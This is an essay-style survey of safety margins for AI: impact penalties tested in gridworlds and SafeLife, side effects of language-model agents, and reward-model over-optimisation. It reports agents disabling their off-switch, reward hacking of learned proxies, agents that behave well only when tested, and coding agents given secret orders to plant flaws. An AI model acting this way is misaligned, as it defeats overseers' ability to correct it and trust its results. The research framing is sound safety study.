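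More capability doesn't always bring more danger. Many smaller harms come from incompetence. For example, a clumsy coding agent may delete a database that a better one would have left alone. Marklund and colleagues argue that catastrophe comes from competence, which is plausible for the worst outcomes.

The demand on an AI system's safeguards depends on its setting as well as its capability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who work on the safety of systems such as flight controls, argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety belongs to a system in its environment, because the harm happens there. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and examines software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. Similarly, an AI model puts much less demand on its safeguards when it drafts letters for a clerk to check than it would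 if it ran a power station.

Nuclear engineers specify the load themselves. They write down the worst conditions the plant must withstand, called the "design basis", and design for those. An AI developer could similarly specify an attack, such as everything a skilled programmer could try in a week with the system's permissions, and test whether the safeguards hold. The specified attack would then be the demand. The developer would use the system's capability to help decide which attack to specify, and might choose one that is too weak.

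Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the AI safety frameworks they examined for relying on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they liken to a fox guarding the henhouse. They point to separate guards that engineers can check thoroughly. A guard that blocks any payment above £1,000 limits the loss from each payment however clever the agent is, but it doesn't limit the total loss, because the agent could make many payments.

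### The penalty as the capacity and temptation as the load

For an agent with an impact penalty, Overman and Bayati's condition gives a ratio with an exact meaning:

safety factor = λκ / B

The condition holds when the factor is at least 1. Both λκ and B are in units of reward, so multiplying the rewards and λ by ten leaves the factor unchanged. This removes the objection that λ, unlike a safety factor, depends on the scale of the reward. The factor also allows for an agent that searches for the harmful action with the smallest measured impact, because κ is the measured impact of that action.

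It shows how much margin a designer can afford, too. In the three-plan example, the modest plan is worth doing only while λ is below its reward per unit of impact. The largest safety factor that leaves the agent useful is therefore

(modest plan's reward / its impact) × (κ / B)

This is 2 in the first version of the example, where B is 10 and κ is 20, but only 0.8 in the second, where κ is 8. Capping the reward raises it to 7.2.

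An agent with a factor below 1 isn't necessarily dangerous, because the action with the highest reward may not be the harmful action with the smallest penalty. Suppose a harmless action has a reward of 10, and the only harmful one has a reward of 0.1 and an impact of 0.1. At λ = 1, the factor is only 0.01, yet the penalty already cancels the harmful action's entire reward. For a more precise figure, a designer can multiply each harmful action's impact by λ, divide by that action's own reward beyond the baseline, and take the lowest result, which is 1 in this example.

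Both versions require her to know the impact of every harmful action, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose λ is 1, B is 10, and every harmful action on her list has an impact of at least 20, so she calculates a factor of 2. If the list is missing a harmful action with an impact of 0.2, the true factor is 0.02. She would have to raise λ to 50 to bring the factor up to 1, and the agent would stop doing anything useful before λ got that high.

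Unlike ropes from one batch, the harmful actions on a designer's list aren't a fair sample of the rest, because she listed only the ones she thought of. Even a fair sample wouldn't be enough. If she drew 1,000 harmful actions at random and found none with an impact below 20, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all harmful actions were below it. But if there are a million harmful actions, that still allows for nearly 3,000 exceptions, any one of which would be enough for the agent to do harm.

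### Software has no "nearly the same"

The computer scientist David Parnas argued in the 1980s that software lacks the continuity engineers rely on when they test physical things. A beam that holds 1,000 kilograms will also hold 990, but a program that correctly handles orders of 999 and 1,001 items may crash at 1,000, because one wrong character in its code can affect that case alone. A successful test is therefore weak evidence that the program will handle similar cases correctly.

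Programs that learn from data have a similar problem. A classifier usually reports low confidence when a case lies near the boundary between two answers. Varshney notes that this makes sense where the classifier has seen many examples, but distance from the boundary means little where it has seen few or none. A language model can also refuse a dangerous request, then comply when a user rewords it. In a reply to a reader of the essay on high-reliability engineering, its author accepts that developers could make a model 99.99% reliable at a specific thing in a specific situation, but adds that nobody has yet built one that users can't trick.

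An impact penalty restores a little continuity, because a test at one λ gives some information about larger values. If an agent always picks the plan with the highest score, raising λ never moves it to a plan with a larger measured impact. Such a plan would have beaten the original choice by even more at the lower λ, where impact was penalized less. But this holds only for one agent with a fixed set of plans, so it doesn't extend to a new task. Measured impact can also fall while real harm rises, as when the chemical plant switches to a smaller quantity of toxic waste.

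### An insider instead of a beam

Some AI safety researchers think a capable system resembles a dishonest employee more than a beam. If it has the wrong goal, it may look for gaps in its safeguards and behave well whenever it thinks someone is testing it. An aeroplane has many parts that engineers understand and can test, and their main job is to keep the failure rates low. An AI agent may be one large network that nobody understands well, connected to a few simple tools.

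This undermines the usual calculation of risk, because the formula for the reliability index β assumes that capacity and demand vary independently. That is reasonable for the strength of steel and the load from wind. Suppose a building has a hundred doors, and each has an independent 1% chance of being unlocked. Someone who tries one door at random has a 1% chance of getting in, but a thief who tries them all has a 63% chance.

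Security engineers routinely design against thieves, so the objection doesn't rule out margins. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that the financial sector uses "design basis threats", which apply the nuclear engineers' idea to attackers. A bank can also require two signatures for a large transfer, which limits the damage if one employee is dishonest. In calculating λκ/B, we already assume that the agent will find the least penalized harmful action. But λκ/B doesn't protect against an agent that tampers with the measurement of impact. Nor does it protect against one whose good behaviour in tests leads the designer to choose too small a λ, and running more of those tests wouldn't help.

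### A load that grows after the test

An AI system's load on its safeguards may grow quickly after a developer has tested them. A system's task horizon is the length of the longest task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), both found that horizons were doubling about every four months, or growing roughly eightfold a year.

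If demand grew at the same rate and capacity stayed fixed, the factor of 1.5 used for aircraft would last a little over two months, the 3.5 for pressure vessels about seven months, and the toxicologists' 100 just over two years. Nobody knows whether the demand on an AI system's safeguards grows in proportion to its task horizon. It could grow more slowly, or jump when a system first becomes able to do something new. The designer can stop the B in λκ/B from growing by capping the reward. But a more capable agent has more available actions, and κ falls if a new one is harmful but has a small measured impact.

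One reply is to test each new system before using it and to increase its powers gradually. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* rejects this with a comparison to atmospheric ignition. If a bomb of a certain size might set fire to the air, exploding one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large doesn't make the full-sized bomb safe. This is right if each test shows only whether the air caught fire, but the essay itself explains that engineers design tests to produce measurements they can compare with a theory. Small bombs could have shown whether the air gained and lost heat at the rates the Los Alamos physicists had predicted. Small agents could be used in the same way to test a theory of how κ changes with capability, but no such theory exists yet.

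### Definitions that hold for one task

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by defining capacity and demand for one task and one class of system. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse conveyor has 12 commands and can face 500 situations, which makes 6,000 combinations. The designer can simulate every combination, decide which are harmful, and calculate κ and B exactly for that simulation. This method doesn't work for a coding agent that can write any program, because there are too many possible programs to list.

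Engineers already limit systems in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants that stay within set limits on pressure, temperature and flow, so that operators don't need to sense the core in detail. Makers of automated cars specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself. A reader of the essay on high-reliability engineering proposed something similar for AI, with systems that are very reliable on narrow tasks. The reader argued that car engineers make cars much safer without solving every problem that cars cause.

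The essay's author replied that this was like designing a car to drive at under 10 kilometres an hour on a warm, dry indoor track, when people will want to drive it fast in cold rain. Companies could earn enormous sums from AI systems that can work for years on things nobody has thought of, and no local definition covers such work. Bloomfield and Rushby raise the related difficulty that developers build general-purpose models without knowing where customers will use them, so the customer would have to do much of the safety analysis and may know very little about the model.

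These are good reasons not to apply a local safety factor beyond its task, but it can still be useful within that task. Engineering safety factors are local too. ASME's 3.5 applies to certain steel vessels built and inspected under its code, and the 1.5 for aircraft applies to loads that aeronautical engineers have spent decades measuring. A factor for the warehouse agent would hold only for that agent, with those commands, in that warehouse, and the designer would have to recalculate it whenever someone installed a new model or gave the agent a new tool.

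## Experiments that vary the coefficient in simulated worlds

A designer who can simulate a warehouse can let the agent do harm there and count it. Experimenters have done this in small artificial worlds since 2019. They build a possible harm into the world, leave it out of the reward, and measure how much damage agents do with different values of λ. Most of these experiments were done by 2022 and used agents that are tiny by present standards.

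### Five gridworlds

The first tests of AUP took place on small boards of squares, where the agent could move in four directions or do nothing. Turner and colleagues built one possible side effect into each of five tasks:

- **Options:** the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck.
- **Damage:** a person paces back and forth, and the agent can bump into them.
- **Correction:** the agent will be off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch.
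- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and can then put it back.
- **Interference:** a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent can block it.

In every task except Offset, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, which ended the episode. The experimenters took 2 points off its score for a side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. Reaching the goal without a side effect scored 1, reaching it with one scored −1, and doing nothing scored 0.

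With λ at its default of 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary rewards, the full version of AUP achieved the best outcome in all five tasks. The experimenters also varied λ in a simpler version that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world to plan with. In Options, this agent began to cause side effects when λ was small. When λ was above 1, it never reached the goal, because finishing was worth 1 − λ, which was negative. The usable range in Options therefore has an upper limit of 1 and a lower limit somewhere below that. Turner and colleagues suggested that a designer could "seemingly" lower λ until the agent became effective, which would work in this task.

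The off-switch task has a different range for λ. An agent can't both reach the goal and leave the switch alone, so the best outcome is for it to accept shutdown and miss the goal. The simpler version and a version that used the starting state as its baseline accepted shutdown only when λ was above 1.

An example from the paper shows why the simpler version needed such a large λ. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is switched on, and later rewards count slightly less, at the rate used in the experiments. Disabling the switch now is then worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, although the agent would lose all 250 if it were shut down. At λ = 0.67, disabling the switch therefore reduces the agent's reward by about 0.003, while reaching the goal earns 1. Above λ = 1, the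 agent probably leaves the switch alone only because the goal is no longer worth reaching.

No single λ works for this agent in both tasks, because Options needs a value below 1 and Correction needs one above 1. The full version measures impact better by simulating nine steps ahead, so that it compares disabling the switch with actually being off. It succeeded in both tasks at λ = 0.67.

Other variants failed in ways researchers had predicted. With λ still at 0.67, the agent whose penalty compared the world with one in which it had never acted put the vase back on the belt. The agent whose penalty compared the world with its starting state blocked the pallet, and the agent penalized only for lost abilities disabled its off-switch.

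### SafeLife and its many possible harms

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a world where one careless move can do much more damage. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. Removing one cell can therefore set off births and deaths across the board.

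The agent walks around adding and removing cells. It earns three points for each living cell it builds in a blue area and one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns earn it nothing, but they are fragile and often in the way. The experimenters measured damage by comparing the final state of the cells with the state they would have reached without the agent.

The penalty was deliberately crude. The agent lost λ points for every cell that differed from its starting state, whatever the cell's colour, and got them back if it restored the cell. The agent's own position and its goals didn't count. This makes λ easy to compare with the task's rewards. At λ = 1, the reward for building one blue cell offsets the penalty for disturbing three others.

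The experimenters trained an agent at each λ and ran it ten times on each of 100 test boards. On boards where nothing moved until the agent arrived, the averages were as follows, with 1 as the maximum possible:

| λ | Building: task done | Building: green damage | Removing: task done | Removing: green damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
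| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Damage falls gradually as λ rises, without the sudden jump that theory predicts for an agent with only a few plans. Averaging over a thousand runs may hide jumps on individual boards. The differences between λ = 1.5 and λ = 2.0 are small enough to be due to chance, since each row comes from a single trained agent per task.

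Wainwright and Eckersley thought a coefficient of 1.0 was a good compromise for both tasks, though they called its safety "still quite poor". At that value, the building agent still did 60% as much green damage as the agent with no penalty. Whether the table contains a usable range of coefficients depends on how much damage counts as serious. A designer who would accept a damage score of 0.25 could use 1.0 for both tasks. If the limit were 0.15, the designer would need a coefficient of at least 1.5, and the building agent would then do little more than half its original work.

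Some boards also contained spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. The same penalty did much worse there:

| λ | Building: task done | Green damage | Yellow damage | Removing: task done | Green damage | Yellow damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
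| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A yellow score of about 0.1 means no damage, because random variation alone produces that much. In the removing task, a λ of 0.5 raised the score from 0.09 to 0.91. Each new yellow cell made the board less like its starting state, so the agent earned points by destroying new cells. Raising λ to 1.5 brought the score back down to 0.11, but only because the agent had almost stopped doing the task.

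On a third kind of board, the agent's only task was to get past constantly changing patterns to an exit worth one point. Its success rate fell from 64% without a penalty to 6.7% at λ = 0.1, with no reduction in green damage. The task was already hard for these agents because they had no memory and easily got stuck in loops, but 0.1 was still far too high. In the same world and with the same penalty, a λ of 0.5 had barely any effect on the agent that built cells on still boards.

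### Raising λ while the agent learns

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP in SafeLife (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020). The earlier gridworlds had only dozens of possible states, so a computer could store a value for each one. SafeLife has billions, so the agent had to estimate the values with neural networks.

Training had three stages. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress each view of the board into a single number. That number, which had no particular meaning, became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect from different positions. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

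The experimenters raised λ slowly because an agent that faces a large penalty from the start may settle on doing nothing before it learns to work carefully. Turner later recommended the opposite, starting with a high λ and lowering it. A rising schedule lets the agent act almost without restraint while it is still learning, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the agent can make damaging mistakes during training. Those mistakes don't matter on a simulated board, but a designer couldn't safely use the schedule to train an agent in a real factory.

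They compared AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty:

| Task | Green damage, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Removing | about 75% | about the same |
| Building, many green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Building with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The crude penalty from 2019 led to less green damage than AUP in the removing task and on the crowded building boards, but the agent earned less reward. On boards with spawners, the agent usually earned no reward under the crude penalty. AUP did better there because it didn't penalize the agent for changes that would have happened anyway.

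Wainwright and Eckersley had expected safety to reduce performance, so it is surprising that a penalty could raise the reward. Turner and colleagues suggested that the penalty had accidentally guided the agent towards good behaviour and helped it learn faster. An agent that had already found the best plan couldn't have gained this way. The results may therefore understate how much the penalty would reduce a more capable agent's reward.

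The experimenters also varied the final value of λ on the building task with few green patterns, trying 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent was more cautious at 0.5 than at 0.1, and at 1 and 5 it stopped moving altogether. These results show roughly where λ becomes too high, but they don't show whether a value below 0.1, such as 0.05, would have protected the green patterns just as well.

Damage also tended to rise when the agents trained on more boards, though AUP still caused less damage than the agent without a penalty. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one gave worse results, although using more had helped in the gridworlds, and the experimenters couldn't explain why.

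### Why the values don't compare

These experiments used values of λ from 0.001 to 5. Because λ multiplied a different quantity in almost every experiment, the values can't be compared directly to judge how careful researchers thought an agent should be.

| Experiment | λ | What λ multiplies | What the agent earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turner and colleagues, gridworlds, 2019 | 0.67 | share of attainable reward gained or lost | 1, once |
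| Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019 | 0 to 2 | number of changed cells | 1 to 3 points a cell |
| Turner and colleagues, SafeLife, 2020 | 0.001 rising to 0.1 | amount of attainable reward gained or lost | 1 to 3 points a cell |
| Turner and colleagues, gridworlds, 2022 | 0.01 | average amount of attainable reward gained or lost | 0.004 a step at the goal |

The λ values in the 2019 and 2022 gridworld experiments can't be compared directly, although both experiments included Options and Damage. The 2019 penalty used the share the agent stood to gain or lose, while the 2022 penalty used the amount, which could be as large as 250 for each auxiliary reward. Suppose an action destroys a tenth of everything the agent could attain. With the 2019 λ of 0.67, the penalty was 0.67 × 0.1, or 0.067. With the 2022 λ of 0.01, it could be 0.01 × 25, or 0.25. The goal was worth about 1 in both cases, if the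 2022 agent is treated as able to stay there indefinitely. On this rough conversion, the λ of 0.01 was nearly four times as strict, even though it is 67 times smaller.

A designer who takes λ from the literature therefore also has to copy the measure of impact, the reward scale and the discounting of later rewards used with it. The first gridworld experiments showed that the discount alone can change how cautious an agent is. When later rewards counted for much less, even ordinary movement incurred a large penalty.

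### Language-model agents

Today's agents are mostly language models that use software tools, and they also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks. The models made changes that the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The test used no impact penalty. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by measuring them in evaluations.

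Overman and Bayati applied an AUP-style penalty to a language model playing a text adventure. With the penalty's coefficient, λ, at zero, the model's rate of avoidable ethical violations was 21.5%. When λ rose and fell in response to violations, the rate dropped to between 6% and 13%, depending on the target. They also tested a moving λ on a coding agent that worked on 300 real software problems and sometimes had secret orders to plant a security flaw. These appear to be the only tests from 2025 or 2026 of an impact penalty with an adjustable coefficient on language-model agents. Both compare a λ of zero with a moving λ, so they don't show the effect of any other fixed value.

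Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, wrote their agent's objective as reward minus side effects, with no coefficient, but in practice they didn't calculate a penalty. A language model listed safety rules for the task, then generated and recombined several possible actions, and another model chose the one that best balanced safety and effectiveness. On simulated tool-use tasks, unsafe behaviour fell from 22% to 7% for GPT-4, with little loss of helpfulness. These are good results for an old model, but there was no coefficient to vary, so they can't show how much extra safety a designer could gain by accepting a less helpful agent.

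One reason for the shortage of such tests, according to Osogami (2025) in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, is that existing impact measures need to observe the state of the world, which is feasible in a gridworld but not in an open-ended setting. Overman and Bayati partly avoided this problem by asking smaller language models to score each action. An office simulation also avoids it, because the computer records every file and message. Running the 201 office tasks at several fixed values of λ could produce a table like the one for SafeLife, which would be useful even though office mistakes are far from catastrophes.

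### Choosing λ for harms nobody built in

Simulation is very good at exposing a faulty penalty. The agents that disabled the off-switch, returned the vase to the belt and destroyed the yellow cells each revealed a mistake in the baseline or the measure of impact. A designer can find such mistakes with little effort and has good reason to reject any penalty that fails this way, whatever its λ. She can also estimate how much useful work is lost for each reduction in damage.

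The value of λ is harder to learn, because it depends on which harms the experimenter counts. In the removing task with spawners, Wainwright and Eckersley measured both green and yellow damage. As λ rose from 0 to 1.0, green damage fell from 0.28 to 0.10, but yellow damage rose to 0.87. An experimenter who recorded only green damage would have concluded that λ = 1.0 made the agent nearly three times safer, though much less productive.

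The choice of λ also depends on how bad each harm is. In the first gridworlds, the experimenters chose to subtract 2 points for a side effect. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing its task. At one λ it always finishes but causes harm in 2% of runs, while at a higher λ it finishes 80% of the time and causes harm in 0.1%. If each harm loses 2 points, the lower λ is better, with an average score of 0.96 against about 0.8. If each harm loses 100 points, the lower λ averages −1 and the higher one 0.7. A small test can also miss a rare harm, as in toxicology. Fifty trials at the lower λ would have about a 36% chance of showing no harm.

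In 2022, Turner and colleagues tested AUP by letting an agent act for ten steps, then giving it one of 1,000 random reward functions and measuring how much reward it could earn in total. In Options, the AUP agent did better than an agent without a penalty on 78% of the functions. In Damage, it did better on only 49%, though its average was slightly higher. They were unsure why Damage gave a different result. On the reward they had designed themselves, which subtracted 2 for the side effect, AUP was far ahead in both worlds. Random rewards are a poor imitation of human values, so this isn't strong evidence that AUP fails to protect what people care about. But it does show that an agent with a penalty can do far better than one without it on the harm being tested, yet beat it on only about half of other objectives.

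The 2020 SafeLife work provides a little evidence about carrying λ from one task to another. The experimenters tuned their settings only on the building task with few green patterns, where AUP removed 72% of the damage. With the same final λ of 0.1, it removed about 25%, 37% and 61% in the other three tasks. The penalty helped every time, but nobody could have predicted how much from the first task, even though all four shared the same rules and points. None of these experiments carried a λ from one simulated world into a different one. According to the 2020 paper, developers "should not blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

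## Experiments that push learned objectives until they fail

Researchers optimise a language model harder and harder against an objective that a model learned from data, and record the point at which the language model's replies start to get worse. They call this decline over-optimisation. The experiment is the closest thing AI has to loading a beam until it breaks, because nobody chose the objective's flaws in advance, whereas the harms in a gridworld are the ones its designer put there.

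Learned objectives usually come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict which reply they prefer and score it higher, then trains the language model to earn high scores. The reward model only approximates what people want, and strong optimisation exposes its mistakes.

### A gold model in place of the truth

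To see when the replies get worse, researchers need to know their true quality, but collecting human judgements at every stage would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy alone and tracked both the proxy's scores and the gold model's.

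The experimenters optimised the proxy score with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning reply was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and at n = 30,000 a reply about potholes did well on both scores. Averaged over many prompts, though, the gold score rose smoothly to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

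### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by its KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the starting model. Let P(x) be the probability of reply x under the optimised model, and Q(x) its probability under the starting model. Then

KL = sum over all replies x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where log is the natural logarithm. If the two models behave identically, KL is zero. If the starting model chooses between two replies with equal probability and the optimised model chooses the first 90% of the time, KL is about 0.37. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n in the study.

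The curves are simpler in terms of d, the square root of KL. With scores measured from the starting model's average, the fitted formulas are

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the reliability index. Roughly, α describes how well the proxy guides the model at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors undo the gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it after seeing all the results.

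β decreased roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size, while for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every proxy. A developer could therefore estimate the curve for a large reward model by over-optimising several small ones. More training data also improved the gold scores, but α and β didn't follow a simple formula as the data increased, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

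The size of the language model mattered less than expected. Models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL. This is encouraging for extrapolating to stronger models, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by present standards. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

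*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, treating GPT-4's judgements as the truth. The formula fitted well, but the quadratic in d used for best-of-n fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than either exact formula.

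### A safety factor for a proxy

These experiments provide measurements for the idea of an objective as a structure under load. Suppose a proxy has α = 2 and β = 0.2 under best-of-n sampling. (The numbers are invented, and the peak lies well beyond the KL of 10 that the study reached with this method.)

| d | KL | Gold score | Share of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 75% |
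| 5 | 25 | 5 | 100% |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 3.75 | 75% |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

A designer who stops at d = 2.5 keeps 75% of the best possible gain. If she treats the peak as the capacity, her safety factor is 5/2.5 = 2. Measured in KL, it is 25/6.25 = 4. Measured in replies sampled, it is about 140 million, because reaching the peak would take about 200 billion replies per prompt instead of 1,400. Unlike a rope's safety factor, this one depends on the unit, because KL is the square of d rather than a constant multiple of it.

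The factor also depends on what counts as failure. If the proxy fails only when the model is worse than it was at the start, the capacity is d = 10, and the same stopping point has a factor of 4 in d and 16 in KL.

Stopping slightly before the peak loses little of the gain. Under the best-of-n formula, a designer who stops 10% short of the peak distance loses only 1% of the gain. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and stopping at half that distance keeps about 85% of the gain for any α and β. But the reinforcement-learning peak is more sensitive to errors in β. If α/β is thought to be 3 and β is really 10% higher, the peak distance is 24% shorter than the designer believes, compared with 9% for best-of-n. Stopping at half the estimated peak distance would avoid passing the true peak in either case.

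The designer can also push the peak further away by collecting new comparisons during training and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k such rounds should add β × d × log k to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same from round to round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds against a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some always remained.

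All these curves show average quality. If one reply in a million were disastrous, the average gold score would hardly change unless the gold model scored that reply extremely low. The gold model can also share the proxy's mistakes or make different ones, and Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out the difference between what people mark as better and what they really want.

### What the KL coefficient restrains

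Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward during RLHF:

objective = reward − KL coefficient × KL

The KL penalty has the same form as an impact penalty, with the starting model as the baseline. Like λ, the KL coefficient has to change with the scale of the reward. A very large value leaves the model unchanged, which is safe only if the starting model was safe.

But KL measures change in the model's outputs, whereas an impact penalty measures change in the world. Suppose a chatbot used to choose at random between two equally friendly greetings and now picks the first 90% of the time. Its KL is about 0.37. A coding agent that used to delete the customer database in one run out of a thousand, and now does so in one out of ten, also has a KL of about 0.37. An impact penalty with a sensible measure would distinguish the two cases. Gao and colleagues made a similar point, that small,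 well-targeted changes can alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. The advantage of KL is that a developer can calculate it from the models' probabilities, without the observations of the world that make impact penalties so hard to apply to language models.

Gao and colleagues trained models with several KL penalty coefficients and found that the gold score was the same for models that had moved the same KL distance, with or without the penalty. The penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have been more misled. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

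If the result holds generally, choosing a KL coefficient amounts to choosing a stopping point, and a designer who can locate the peak could calculate the coefficient from it. The same wouldn't follow for λ, because an impact penalty changes which plan the agent prefers as well as how far it goes.

### Rare errors of enormous size

The gold curves show what usually happens as KL grows, but a small KL doesn't always mean that the proxy's errors are under control. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail to protect when those errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.)

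Suppose the proxy mistakenly assigns a reward of a million to one useless reply, which the starting model produces once in a trillion prompts. Training raises this to once in 10,000. The average reward goes up by 100, yet KL is less than 0.002 because the model behaves as before in the other 9,999 cases. If the proxy's error were light-tailed, the starting model would produce such an extreme reward much less often. An exponential tail would imply a probability of e^(−1,000,000), and raising that to once in 10,000 prompts would take a KL of about 100.

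In the heavy-tailed case, the KL coefficient would have to exceed about 57,000 before this change stopped paying. At that value, the model would need an extra 21,000 points of reward to justify choosing the better of two replies 90% of the time instead of half the time. The penalty would block ordinary improvement long before it blocked the exploit. (The χ² divergence behind the correlation-based coefficient reacts much more strongly, and is about 10,000 for the same exploit.)

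Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any chosen reward level and KL limit, some model has an average reward above that level and a KL below that limit. When the true value is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the proxy's errors, such a model can be no better than the starting model. More reassuringly, they proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, lowering the KL coefficient towards zero raises the true value without limit.

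*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation stays useful as long as the true value has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes heavier, further optimisation stops helping and eventually does harm.

The theorem shows that bad models exist near the starting model, but training won't necessarily find one. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that ordinary training would increase both reward and KL. They tested two open reward models on random text and on a chatbot's replies, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for extreme rewards found little to exploit. Using the best input 1% of the time would have required a KL of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

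But Gao and colleagues had seen gold scores fall, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, since replies that the proxy overrates may also tend to be bad ones. If so, the KL penalty isn't guaranteed to work even with light tails. Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed case but can introduce a new error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A designer worried about catastrophes has the same problem, because the cap removes the tail, which contains the events that matter most to her.

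### Locating the peak in advance

Outside such experiments, the designer has no gold model she can use to check whether she has passed the peak. Researchers have looked for ways to locate the peak with less information.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a single sample of replies to calculate how far a proxy can be optimised before true reward stops rising. The method is to score each reply for true reward and rank it by its proxy score. Best-of-n sampling selects a reply at percentile u with relative frequency n × u^(n − 1), so the same sample gives the expected true reward for every n. An algorithm called HedgeTune then finds the n at which this stops rising. In tests with a gold model and proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, it located the peak when there was one and recommended not optimising at all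 when the proxy was misleading from the start.

The calibration sample has to be large because strong selection mostly picks replies whose proxy scores are rare. When the highest-scoring of n = 1,000 replies wins, about 63% of winners come from the top thousandth of proxy scores. A calibration sample of 1,000 replies would contain about one reply from that range.

Khalaf and colleagues also claim to prove that any true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. This seems too broad. Suppose replies between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score are worth 1, those in the top ten-thousandth are also worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The average true reward is then 0.40 for n = 1, 0.60 for n = 3, 0.01 for n = 50 and almost 1 for n = 100,000, so it has two turning points. The claim does hold if true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, but a designer can't assume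 that pattern for scores she has never sampled.

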